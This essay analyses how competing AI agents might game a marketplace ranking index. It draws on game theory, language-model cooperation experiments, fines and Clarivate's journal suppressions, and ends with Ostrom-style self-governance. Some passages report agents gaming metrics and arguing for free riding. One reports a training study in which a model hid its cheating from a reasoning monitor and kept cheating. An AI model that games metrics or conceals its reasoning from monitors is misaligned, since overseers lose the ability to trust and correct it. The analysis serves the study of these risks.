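Each seller holds back until the other manipulates, and from then on manipulates forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Breaking the peace gains a seller p/2 − c once. In every later period it loses (1 − k)p²/2 + c, the difference between mutual restraint and mutual manipulation. Holding back pays if δ is at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which simplifies to

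δ* = (p − 2c)/(p − kp² + p²).

The table shows this threshold when mutual manipulation leaves 40% of the market (k = 0.4).

| Chance that manipulation works (p) | Cost (c) | One-time gain | Loss in each later period | Threshold (δ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

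Cheaper manipulation makes restraint harder because each seller gains more by starting and spends less to continue once both are doing it.

The costs in Hu's calibration range from $15 to $450, based on what one set of published experiments on manipulating rankings cost to run. If the sellers compete for $5,000 of profit per period, a $50 manipulation has a c of 0.01. With profits from $1,000 to $100,000, c could range from 0.00015 to 0.45. That range is too wide to show whether restraint is likely in any actual market, though c is very small when the profit is large.

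### How a partial defence can backfire

Suppose a search company improves its filters and halves the success rate of manipulation from 80% to 40%. If manipulation costs 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.51 to 0.40, so restraint becomes easier. If it costs only 0.01, the threshold rises from 0.66 to 0.77, so two sellers with a δ of 0.7 would hold back before the improvement but not after it.

The filters roughly halve the sellers' gain from manipulating first, but they reduce the later loss by more than two thirds. That loss comes mainly from both manipulations working at once, which has probability p² and so falls much faster than p. Because the loss shrinks more than the gain, the threshold rises at first as manipulation becomes less likely to work. At this cost, it peaks at about 0.80 when the success rate is 20%, and it doesn't drop below its original 0.66 until the rate is down to about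 6%.

An operator who doesn't know how patient the sellers are could still reasonably install the filters. If both sellers manipulate, the market is worth 0.62 per period without the filters and 0.90 with them. Sellers with a δ below 0.66 would manipulate either way, so the filters save much of the value that manipulation would otherwise destroy. The filters make things worse only for sellers with a δ between 0.66 and 0.77, where the market falls from its full value of 1 to 0.90.

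The backfire also depends on how the sellers retaliate. Under tit-for-tat, a seller answers one manipulation with one of its own and then forgives. The cheat gains p/2 − c and later loses p/2, so Hu's threshold becomes 1 − 2c/p, which falls as the defence improves. But the threshold is very high when c is small. With c at 0.01, halving p from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the threshold only from 0.975 to 0.95.

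Hu also claims that capping the success rate can be futile because sellers may prefer a weaker manipulation that the cap doesn't restrict. This is less convincing because it assumes that the rival will retaliate with an equally weak one. If the cost is fixed and each seller chooses independently, each does best with the strongest manipulation available, whatever the other chooses, so the cap does constrain them.

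### When sellers see only noisy scores

In the model, each seller learns at the end of each period whether the other manipulated. Hu calls this the best case for cooperation, because real sellers see only public signals such as rankings and traffic. A rival that jumps from tenth to second on an index may have gamed it, had a lucky month or built a better agent.

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a similar problem in 1984, for a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price can mean that a member secretly sold too much or that demand was weak. In their model, the firms start a price war whenever the price falls below a set level, and return to restraint after a fixed time. They fight these wars even though they know nobody has cheated, because excusing low prices would give every member a reason to cheat.

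A small extension of Hu's model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that sellers detect manipulation with probability d, raise a false alarm with probability f in a period without any, and never return to restraint after an alarm. Restraint then requires

δ ≥ gain/[(1 − f) × gain + (d − f) × loss].

When p is 0.8 and c is 0.01, a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% raise the threshold from 0.66 to 0.83. Even among patient sellers, restraint would last only ten periods on average before a false alarm ended it. If sellers return to restraint after a while, as in Green and Porter's model, false alarms do less harm, but cheating also becomes less risky.

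Unlike the cartel's members, companies that treated every sudden rise in an index as a breach would sometimes retaliate against real improvement, which the metric's users want.

### More agents

Restraint between two sellers depends on the more tempted one, as Hu shows for sellers who differ in cost, success rate or patience. The larger the group, the more extreme its most tempted member is likely to be. If gaming ability follows the exponential distribution used earlier, the most able of five agents has on average 2.3 times the mean ability, and the most able of 50 has 4.5 times. The others can tolerate one or two agents gaming the metric, but each agent that does so gives others a reason to follow.

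Retaliation also becomes less precise as the group grows. A seller with one rival knows whom it is punishing, but an agent among 50 that responds to gaming by gaming also hurts the honest agents.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups whose members see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. They had three small recent models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, write strategies for three games under either a selfish or a public-spirited instruction, and then code each one. In a simulation, 512 users adopted these strategies and tended to copy other users who earned more. The table shows the groups' total payoff after 2,000 generations, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best).

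| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster, which takes half the group | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

The design accounts for part of the collapse. In the first game, each contribution doubles and the whole group shares the result, so a contributor gets back half of her contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. A real index might have the same property, as in the example where each agent bears its share of a $10 loss. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the weaker incentive from the difficulty of responding to a crowd.

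Tewolde and colleagues had models play repeated games, then simulated users switching to the models that earned the most. Average cooperation with fixed partners rose from 0.59 to 0.99. Each agent had only one or two partners, could see what they had done, and would probably meet them again, so models that defected lost their partners' cooperation and earned less. Competition between agents seems to favour restraint when an agent's partners can respond to its cheating, and to favour gaming when the harm is spread across a large group.

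### Cheap new names

Reputation could replace repeated dealings with the same partner, if agents can see how a stranger has treated others. It fails if a cheat can come back under another name. For example, a company on the marketplace index might retire an agent that customers no longer trust and relaunch it with new branding.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in 2001, for online communities where anyone could register a new pseudonym for free. Members can still sustain a good deal of cooperation, but only by treating newcomers badly until they have earned trust. If newcomers were as welcome as established members, a cheat would lose nothing by starting again under a new name. This treatment also hurts honest newcomers. In Hu's example with p at 0.8 and c at 0.01, one successful round of cheating gains 0.39, so a new name would have to cost its owner at least that much,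 or 78% of what an honest seller earns in a period. Friedman and Resnick suggest replacing the poor treatment of newcomers with entry fees, or with names that each person can get only once.

Language models may not apply this kind of distrust. Tewolde and colleagues also ran games in which partners changed every round and each agent saw its partner's recent record. Cooperation averaged 0.32, and fell to 0.23 when agents also saw the records of their partner's earlier partners. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against agents that had just defected, which would give a cheat a strong reason to discard its record. But agents without a history probably appeared only in the first round, when everyone was new, so the models may have been more cooperative at the start of a game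 rather than toward newcomers in particular.

The effect of a reputation also depends on how others judge a refusal to cooperate. The simplest rule credits every cooperative act and penalises every refusal. Under this rule, an agent that refuses to deal with a known cheat damages its own record, so fewer agents refuse. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tested which rules models apply when judging people who give or withhold help. Most model families were moving away from the simplest rule towards one that excuses refusals to help someone with a bad reputation. Only Llama 3.3 70B applied a norm that could maximise cooperation. Nearly all the models' judgements also varied with the gender and cultural background that a person's name suggested, which would be a serious flaw in any system that kept reputations for a marketplace.

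### Copies of one model

Many competing agents may run on the same language model. Copies that receive similar instructions tend to make similar choices, which can favor restraint. Suppose the two sellers in Hu's example meet only once. Holding back earns a seller 0.50 if the rival also holds back and 0.10 if it doesn't. Manipulating earns 0.30 if the rival also manipulates and 0.89 if it doesn't. A seller that expects its rival to match its choice at least 80% of the time, whichever choice it makes, will expect to earn more by holding back.

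Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, since its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. The dispute matters less for the model's developer, whose training decisions affect all the copies at once.

Correlated choices can also lead agents to game a metric together. Willis and colleagues grouped strategies from the same model. In the shared-fund game, groups of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies earned nearly the lowest total possible, whereas groups of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's selfish strategies still did well. Whether copies of a model restrain themselves depends on the model and what its users have told it.

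Cooperation can also depend on trivial details. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models in several classic experiments. Swapping the order of the two possible actions in the instructions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. If thousands of agents shared that model and a similar prompt, a small edit could turn them all from restraint to gaming at once.

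If identical copies all gamed the index, the inflation would be the same for everyone and users could subtract it. The index would lose more information if some agents ran on a model that games it and others on one that doesn't.

### Conventions and restraint

A convention, such as driving on the right, is a rule that each party wants to follow as long as the others do. Restraint from gaming is different because each agent would gain by gaming the metric even while the others held back. Experiments with language models have produced conventions much more readily than restraint.

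Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, let 24 copies of a model interact in random pairs. Each agent picked one of ten letters, winning 100 points if its partner picked the same letter and losing 50 if not. It remembered only its last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. The whole population still settled on one letter with each of the four models they tested. Groups of up to 200 agents did too. However, *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites other work in which agents agreed on an arbitrary choice only below a certain group size, which varied by model.

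Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter. Once this committed minority was large enough, everybody else switched. The necessary share ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on how strongly it favored the established letter. Bin Tareaf uses an experiment with people as a benchmark. Its tipping point was between 21% and 25%.

These experiments don't show that a few committed honest agents could turn a marketplace around. The agents in them switched because matching the minority had become the way to win points, and selfish agents have no such reason to copy honest ones. In Hu's example, a seller gains 0.39 by manipulating when its rival holds back and 0.20 when its rival also manipulates, so an honest rival roughly doubles the gain from manipulating.

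Conventions could still help restraint indirectly. Companies may disagree about whether asking a satisfied customer for a rating counts as gaming. If they do, conditional cooperators will retaliate against conduct that the other side considers innocent. A shared rule, such as not asking for ratings until the customer has checked the work, would make breaches easier to recognise, though companies would still be tempted to commit them.

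Barrie and Törnberg argued in 2025 that the agents in the letter game might just have been reproducing similar experiments from their training data rather than negotiating. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that they had deliberately used an established experiment so that they could compare the results with those for people and with theory.

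In Bin Tareaf's replication, agents that saw the same list of names in the same order converged largely because they preferred the same names, which helps explain part of the original result. When he gave each agent its own random order, convergence took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. The agents could coordinate through interaction, but much of their earlier convergence had come from their similarity. In a marketplace with agents from several developers, there would be less of that similarity to help them coordinate.

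### Restraint across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early test of restraint itself. In each round, an agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount. Giving made the group richer but the giver poorer, and no two agents met twice. The giver could see how generous the recipient had been in its last turn as a giver, and some of what the recipient's earlier partners had done. After 12 rounds, the six richest of the 12 agents survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. The experiment ran for ten generations.

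Cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't grow reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. In the three Claude runs where it grew, agents initially gave away an average of 50 to 54% of their resources, compared with 44 and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is a threshold of initial generosity below which a population is bound to end in mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish that such a threshold exists, but the idea fits Tirole's result that the same agents can end up honest or corrupt depending on their past.

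Cooperation may have grown because Claude drifted towards generosity with each rewrite, rather than because norms rewarded generous agents. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises the same concern and adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to separate drift from selection.

These models are now old, and each population contained only one of them. Newer evidence is no more encouraging about unaided restraint. In the first round of Bin Tareaf's version of the shared-fund game, eight of 11 models contributed about as much as people do, but none matched people by the end. Across more than 9,000 runs of all his experiments, the only finding he rated as robust was that the models formed conventions.

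## Sanctions against gaming

When agents don't refrain from gaming on their own, penalties can make it unprofitable. The size of the penalty needed depends on how often gaming goes undetected and how often the enforcer punishes honest agents by mistake.

### How large a fine must be

Suppose the marketplace operator fines agents for gaming the index. It catches a gaming agent with probability q, wrongly fines an honest one with probability f, and charges F each time. If gaming brings in G, an agent that games expects G − qF and an honest one expects −fF. Honesty therefore pays at least as well if

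(q − f)F ≥ G.

Suppose an agent gains 1 per period by gaming, a gaming agent is fined with probability q = 0.3, and an honest agent is fined by mistake with probability f = 0.1. The fine must then be at least 5 to deter gaming, and an honest agent expects to lose 0.5 per period to mistaken fines. If q is no higher than f, no fine deters gaming.

When the fine is just large enough, the honest agent's expected loss is G/(q/f − 1), so it depends on the ratio of the two rates. In the table, the operator starts by auditing half the agents, using audits that catch 60% of gaming and wrongly flag 20% of honest agents.

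| Enforcement | q | f | Fine needed | Honest agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit half the agents | 30% | 10% | 5 | 0.50 |
| Audit every agent | 60% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Audit half, with fewer false alarms | 30% | 3% | 3.7 | 0.11 |
| Fine only if two independent checks, each with the first row's rates, agree | 9% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.13 |
| Audit half, with less accurate audits | 15% | 10% | 20 | 2.00 |

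Auditing everyone halves the fine but does not protect honest agents, who need more accurate audits. Fining an agent only after a second, independent flag protects them well, but requires a fine of 12.5, which a small company may be unable to pay. Graduated sanctions, one of Ostrom's principles for governing a commons, offer similar protection because an honest agent is rarely flagged often enough to reach the heavy penalties.

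Mistaken fines can take a large part of an honest agent's income. In Hu's example of two competing sellers, a seller gains 0.39 by manipulating first and earns 0.50 per period by holding back. With the rates in the first row, the fine must be 1.95, and an honest seller, on average, loses 39% of its income to mistaken fines.

If the fine deters all gaming, the only agents who pay it are honest ones flagged by mistake. Among 100 honest agents, the operator would fine ten per period. It couldn't waive those fines even if it knew that nobody was gaming, because agents who expected a waiver would start to game. Green and Porter's cartel has to fight its price wars for the same reason.

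### Deterring most agents may not be enough

A flat fine deters agents that gain little from gaming but not those that gain the most. This can make the index worse in the linear model, where gaming ability followed an exponential distribution with a mean and variance of 1.

Suppose the chance of detection doesn't depend on how much an agent games, and the fine deters the 86% of agents with less than twice the average gaming ability. Most agents now add nothing to their scores while a few still add a lot, so gaming varies slightly more between agents than it did without the fine. The scores therefore explain 66% of the variance in quality, down from 68%. The fine reduces wasted effort, but it makes the index more informative only once it deters about 92% of agents.

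A penalty that grows with each gamed point avoids this problem because it makes all agents game less. With an expected fine of 0.3 per gamed point, the scores explain 80% of the variance. But the operator has to estimate how many points an agent gained by gaming, which is harder than showing that it gamed at all.

### Why detection is the weak point

Agents design their gaming to look like quality, because an obviously gamed score would win them no customers. Enforcement also changes which methods they use. The language model judge that Nimase and colleagues tested caught product descriptions padded with statistics or quotations much more often than it caught general improvements. Given its error rates, a fine of about 1.5 times the gain would deter the padding, but deterring the general improvements would take a fine of four times the gain.

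A marketplace that fined sellers twice the gain would therefore push them from padding to general improvements. Its detection rate would fall from about 75% to 31%, even with the same judge and threshold. A detection rate measured before anyone faces a fine is therefore likely to overstate the rate once fines apply.

### Who pays for punishing

Competing agents know how gaming is done in their field and may notice cases that the operator misses, so they could investigate and punish one another. But this takes effort, and all the agents that rely on the index share the benefit. Each would prefer to leave the work to the others, a problem known as second-order free riding.

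In the earlier example, one act of gaming drives away $10 of business, and all the agents share the loss equally. Suppose an agent could prevent it by spending $1 on punishment. In a group of five, the punisher saves $2, more than it spends. In a group of 20 it saves only $0.50, so a selfish agent won't punish, even though doing so would leave the group $9 better off.

People punish more than this calculation predicts. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi (1986) had groups of four in Japan repeatedly decide how much money to contribute to the group. The experimenter doubled each contribution and shared it among the other members. In some groups, people could also pay into a punishment fund, and the lowest contributor then lost either the amount in the fund or three times as much. People paid into the fund, and contributions to the group rose most when the penalty was tripled. Those who trusted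 others least contributed little to the group when there was no punishment, but they paid more than others into the punishment fund.

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) tested fines in groups of eight that invested tokens in a shared resource. The return per token fell as the group invested more. In some versions, members could discuss their plans once or pay a fee to fine one another. The table shows the groups' earnings from the resource as a share of the maximum possible.

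| Arrangement | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither discussion nor fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion only | 55% | 55% |
| One discussion, with fines introduced by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines the group chose to adopt | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion improved behaviour but cost more than they gained. They worked best in groups that had agreed on a plan and chosen to enforce it, and members of those groups rarely needed to use them.

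The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens per round. Each token a member contributed paid 0.4 tokens to everyone in the group, including the contributor. The groups played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, members could spend tokens to take away a share of another member's earnings for that round. In groups that stayed together, average contributions were about 17 tokens with punishment and 7.5 without. In groups that changed every round, they were about 11.5 and 3.7. People paid to punish others even in the changing groups, where somebody else was likely to benefit from the improved behaviour.

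Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without in each of 30 rounds. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but 93% did by the end. Contributions in that group rose almost to the maximum, while those in the other group fell towards zero.

People sometimes punish contributors as well as free riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 people in 16 cities worldwide. In some cities, people frequently punished members who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Punishment of contributors was more common where people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion and where the rule of law was weaker.

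Competition on an index could make this worse. An agent moves up the ranking when an agent above it is punished, so it can gain more by accusing an honest leader than by accusing a cheat near the bottom.

### Language-model agents with the power to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted Gürerk's experiment for language models. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds, and in each round they chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group, which multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. The agents couldn't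 communicate, received new labels every round, and weren't told what to aim for.

The first four models in the table are traditional, and the others are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share contributing 5 or fewer | Share choosing sanctions | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
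| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every traditional one. Some of the reasoning models' written explanations included explicit arguments for free riding. But o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning settings, so more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting each come from one run, compared with five for the others.

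Punishment also used up much of what cooperation produced. Agents earn 40 tokens per round if nobody contributes and 52 if everyone contributes everything. At its high setting, o3-mini contributed enough to earn about 47.5 but ended up with 37.0. The difference was lost to sanctions, each of which takes one token from the punisher and three from the target. GPT-4o hardly ever punished and earned the most, though Llama contributed far more.

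People in Gürerk's experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, but every model rewarded more often than it punished. The cooperative models may therefore have contributed for reasons largely unrelated to the threat of punishment. The experiment with models can't show whether this is true because the agents always had the sanctioning group available.

Bin Tareaf compared the same game with and without punishment, using small open-weight models in groups of four. Punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by as much as 53% of an agent's endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. Several models already contributed nearly everything without punishment, so they had little room to improve, but this doesn't explain why others got worse.

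*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar failure. In the human experiment used for comparison, the option to punish raised final contributions by about twelve tokens, but it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens in language models of every size tested. Agents that had been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round. Where models showed the antisocial pattern most strongly, it was present from the first round, before anyone had been punished, so revenge can't explain it.

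Peer punishment also did badly in a simulated market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered three kinds of goods for 200 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise its own utility and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Honest agents averaged 1,209 points over the run when agents could only communicate, but 685 when agents could also spend one point to deduct three from another, the lowest result of the eight arrangements.

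Second-order free riding, which Ng and Shen blame for this, can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished and trade had continued as before, the agents would have earned about as much as with communication alone. But they earned far less even in the first 50 rounds (189 points against 318), before the researchers added agents programmed to cheat. Punishment or the trade lost because of it must have reduced their earnings, unless chance explains the gap, since each arrangement was run only once. Under an automatic regulator that issued warnings, fines and suspensions, the honest agents earned 1,288 points.

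These results may not hold for the leading models of 2026, which neither Bin Tareaf nor Ng and Shen tested. Still, language-model agents seem little inclined to set up peer punishment themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but they always left enforcement to an overseer or the simulation software and never proposed that agents pay to punish each other.

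### Clarivate's suppressed journals

Academic publishing has long relied on an outside enforcer against metric gaming. A journal's impact factor for a given year is the number of citations that year to what it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. Many institutions use it to judge journals, and authors use it to decide where to submit. The company Clarivate publishes impact factors every June but leaves out those of journals whose citations look abnormal, which it calls suppression.

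Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) describes two abnormal citation patterns. One is excessive self-citation, where an unusually large share of a journal's citations come from its own articles. Clarivate compares the journal with others in its field and checks how much its rank would change without the self-citations. The other is citation stacking, where one journal cites another unusually often and concentrates those citations on the two years that count. Suppression lasts a year. The journal stays in Clarivate's database, and its publisher can appeal with data.

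Clarivate publishes these criteria but keeps the exact thresholds secret to make them harder to game. It makes no judgement about intent, so it doesn't have to prove that an editor meant to cheat, but it will sometimes penalise journals that have an innocent explanation.

Retraction Watch, a news site that covers problems in scientific publishing, reports that Clarivate suppressed 33 journals for self-citation in 2020, 10 journals in 2021, three in 2022 (Retraction Watch, 2024), four in 2023 (*Truly devastating*, 2023), 17 in 2024 (Retraction Watch, 2024) and 20 in 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025). These numbers can't show whether gaming is rising or falling, because Clarivate changed its method for self-citation in 2020 and added about 7,200 journals to its rankings in 2024.

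Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 16 journals for self-citation and four for stacking. Self-citations made up 92% of the citations in *Media Education*'s impact factor. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations in the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*'s impact factor, and 83% of all its citations to that journal fell within the two-year window used to calculate the impact factor. Both journals in a stacking pair lose their impact factors, so a journal could be penalized for citations its editors did not solicit.

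The 2025 suppressions amount to less than 0.1% of the ranked journals, which number 22,643 according to Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026). By acting only on extreme cases, Clarivate probably keeps f very low, but q may be low too. If it caught one gaming journal in 20, losing the impact factor would deter gaming only if it hurt at least 20 times as much as gaming helps. The penalty is severe, and one editor called it "truly devastating".

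The publishers of two journals won appeals against suppression in 2020 by supplying data that explained the journals' unusual citations, Clarivate's editor-in-chief for the database wrote in Retraction Watch's *The positive case for suppression* (2020). One was *Zootaxa*, which publishes a large share of all descriptions of new animal species, so taxonomists who write for it can hardly avoid citing it. At least two other journals publicly contested their suppression that year, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Biased’ and ‘unethical’*.

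Clarivate says that suppression is meant to keep distorted figures out of the rankings, not to punish journals. That goal is reasonable even if suppression deters nobody, because removing a false score makes the remaining ones more useful. But Clarivate already calculates each journal's rank without self-citations to measure the distortion, and it could publish that corrected rank instead of withholding the impact factor for a year. Suppression for self-citation therefore does more than correct the figures, and it works as a penalty whatever its purpose.

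A more recent case shows how gaming can look like good practice. Reporting guidelines tell researchers which details a paper should include, and the *International Journal of Surgery* required authors to cite them. *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* recounts a Retraction Watch investigation, published in March 2026, which found that this requirement had inflated the journal's impact factor. A week later, Clarivate stopped adding new content from the journal and several related ones to its database. Clarivate acted after the investigation came out, so its statistical checks may not have exposed the practice.

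### What a fine means to an AI agent

In the experiments with language models, a punished agent lost tokens that nobody could spend. Its model's weights didn't change, and the penalty was only text in its next prompt. The experiments therefore show how models respond to a description of punishment, and are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a fine.

A fine deters gaming only if it falls on someone who can change what the agent does. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) shows that whether it does depends on rules outside the software. In the paper's simulation, 16 agents and 16 exact copies of their planning software carried out 64 tasks under three sets of rules. The work was the same each time, but who owed it and who was paid for it differed.

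Under the first of three sets of rules, each copy was a new supplier with its own account, so a fine would reach only that account, which might be empty. Under the second, the original provider licensed the copy, and a temporary agent without an account did the work and disappeared, so an operator would have to fine the provider. Under the third, copies inherited their predecessor's commitments but not its money. Gurney and Morstatter leave open when copies should inherit liabilities. Every task in the simulation succeeded, so it didn't test how liability affects behaviour.

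If an owner can abandon an account, a fine can take no more than the account's balance plus the price of a new one. Suppose deterrence requires a fine of 5, but the account holds 2 and a new one costs 0.5. The owner loses at most 2.5, so at the rates used earlier, gaming raises the expected penalty by only 0.5 compared with honesty, half of what the agent gains. Cheap new identities undermine reputation in the same way. The operator could require a deposit of 5 or bill the company behind the agent.

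A company fined for its agent's gaming can change the agent's instructions or switch to another model, but it often hasn't trained the model itself. If the tendency to game metrics comes from training, the developer is best placed to remove it. However, the fine affects the developer only if customers leave or a contract passes on the cost.

A developer could also include fines in the reward used to train the agent. The deterrence condition then applies to average rewards, whether or not the agent has any concept of punishment. But training can discourage some methods of gaming while reinforcing others. With a gain of 1 from gaming, a fine of 5 and false alarms 10% of the time, honest work earns an average of −0.5. A method that the operator catches half the time earns −1.5, so training discourages it. One that the operator catches only 10% of the time earns +0.5, so training reinforces it.

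In a 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure to perform, the model learned to keep its intentions out of that reasoning and went on cheating. Penalties that feed into training may therefore reduce visible gaming while making the rest harder to find.

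## Self-governance by the agents who are measured

The penalties discussed so far come from an operator, or from rivals who each decide alone whom to punish. The companies on an index could instead agree on rules against gaming, share the cost of checking, and change the rules that don't work. Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems this way.

### What Ostrom found

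Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) described communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain, the Philippines and elsewhere that managed shared resources themselves, although many people had thought a commons needed either private owners or government control. Some of these communities' institutions lasted and others failed, so Ostrom looked for what set the lasting ones apart. Their specific rules differed, but they shared eight general features, which she called design principles.

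The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* defines a robust institution as one that makes the resource more likely to last and whose rules people follow across generations. Failed institutions usually lacked these features. This pattern across cases doesn't prove that adding the features to a failing commons would rescue it.

Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. The lowest level covers daily matters such as how much each person may take and who checks. The middle level covers how those rules are made, and the top level covers who may take part in making them. The lower levels are easier to change, so a village can adjust a quota without reconsidering who gets to vote.

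People in laboratory experiments also overharvest less when they can simply talk to each other, as Ostrom noted in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*. Agents on a marketplace are isolated and often anonymous unless somebody gives them a way to talk.

### The eight principles applied to the index

The table gives one possible rule for the marketplace index under each principle.

| Principle | Possible rule for the index |
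|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only agents registered by an identified company may appear |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Each type of task has its own tests and limits |
| Collective choice | The companies whose agents appear vote on the rules |
| Monitoring | The companies appoint auditors and can dismiss them |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning comes first, then suspension, then removal |
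| Cheap conflict resolution | A company can appeal within days at little cost |
| Outside recognition | The operator and regulators accept rules that the companies make |
| Nested levels | Bookkeeping agents have their own rules within those of the whole marketplace |

Boundaries are harder to draw around software agents than around villagers because a company can copy an agent or relaunch it under a new name. Membership should therefore belong to the company. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites a count of more than 770,000 registered agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, of which about 12% were active during the period studied. Equal rights for every registered agent would give most of the rights to inactive accounts. The index also needs a boundary around its users, because each new marketplace that uses it for hiring raises the reward for gaming it.

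Software makes it easier to fit rules to local conditions, since an operator can run different tests for translation and bookkeeping at little extra cost. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, another version of the list, states this principle as a proportion between benefits and costs. The agents that win the most work would then pay the most towards audits, and a marketplace can easily calculate each agent's share. But a rule against one method of gaming may be useless after the next model update, whereas rules for a pasture can last for generations because sheep keep grazing the same way.

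Agents can discuss and draft rules with little time or effort, so taking part in collective choice is easier for them than for farmers with a day's work to do. Deciding how to allocate votes is harder. A company can gain votes by launching copies if each agent has a vote, while a rule of one vote per company gives a firm with a single agent as much say as a firm with half the market. Even a fair vote can produce a bad metric, since three of the five agents in the earlier example would gain from an index of pure noise.

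In Ostrom's account of self-governed commons, monitors either use the resource themselves or answer to those who do. AI agents could examine thousands of completed jobs in the time a person needs for one, but they would have to detect scores that overstate the quality of the work, and gaming is designed to hide the overstatement. Monitoring can also use up the resource, because agents may learn to recognise each hidden test task that an auditor runs.

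Graduated sanctions depend on a record of earlier offences. Software can keep that record perfectly, but an owner can escape it by abandoning the account. The community also has to decide how to count offences by copies of the same agent, a problem villages never had. If one faulty update makes a thousand copies break a rule at once, it could treat this as a single first offence or as a thousand separate ones.

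Agents can file and answer appeals in seconds, so disputes take little effort, but this also lets companies routinely contest every penalty. A fair hearing may require auditors to disclose which test tasks exposed the agent, which would make those tasks useless for future audits.

Companies probably find it harder than villagers do to get outside authorities to recognize their right to govern themselves. Regulators have reason to be wary when competitors jointly decide which agents customers can find, because the competitors could also use that power against those customers.

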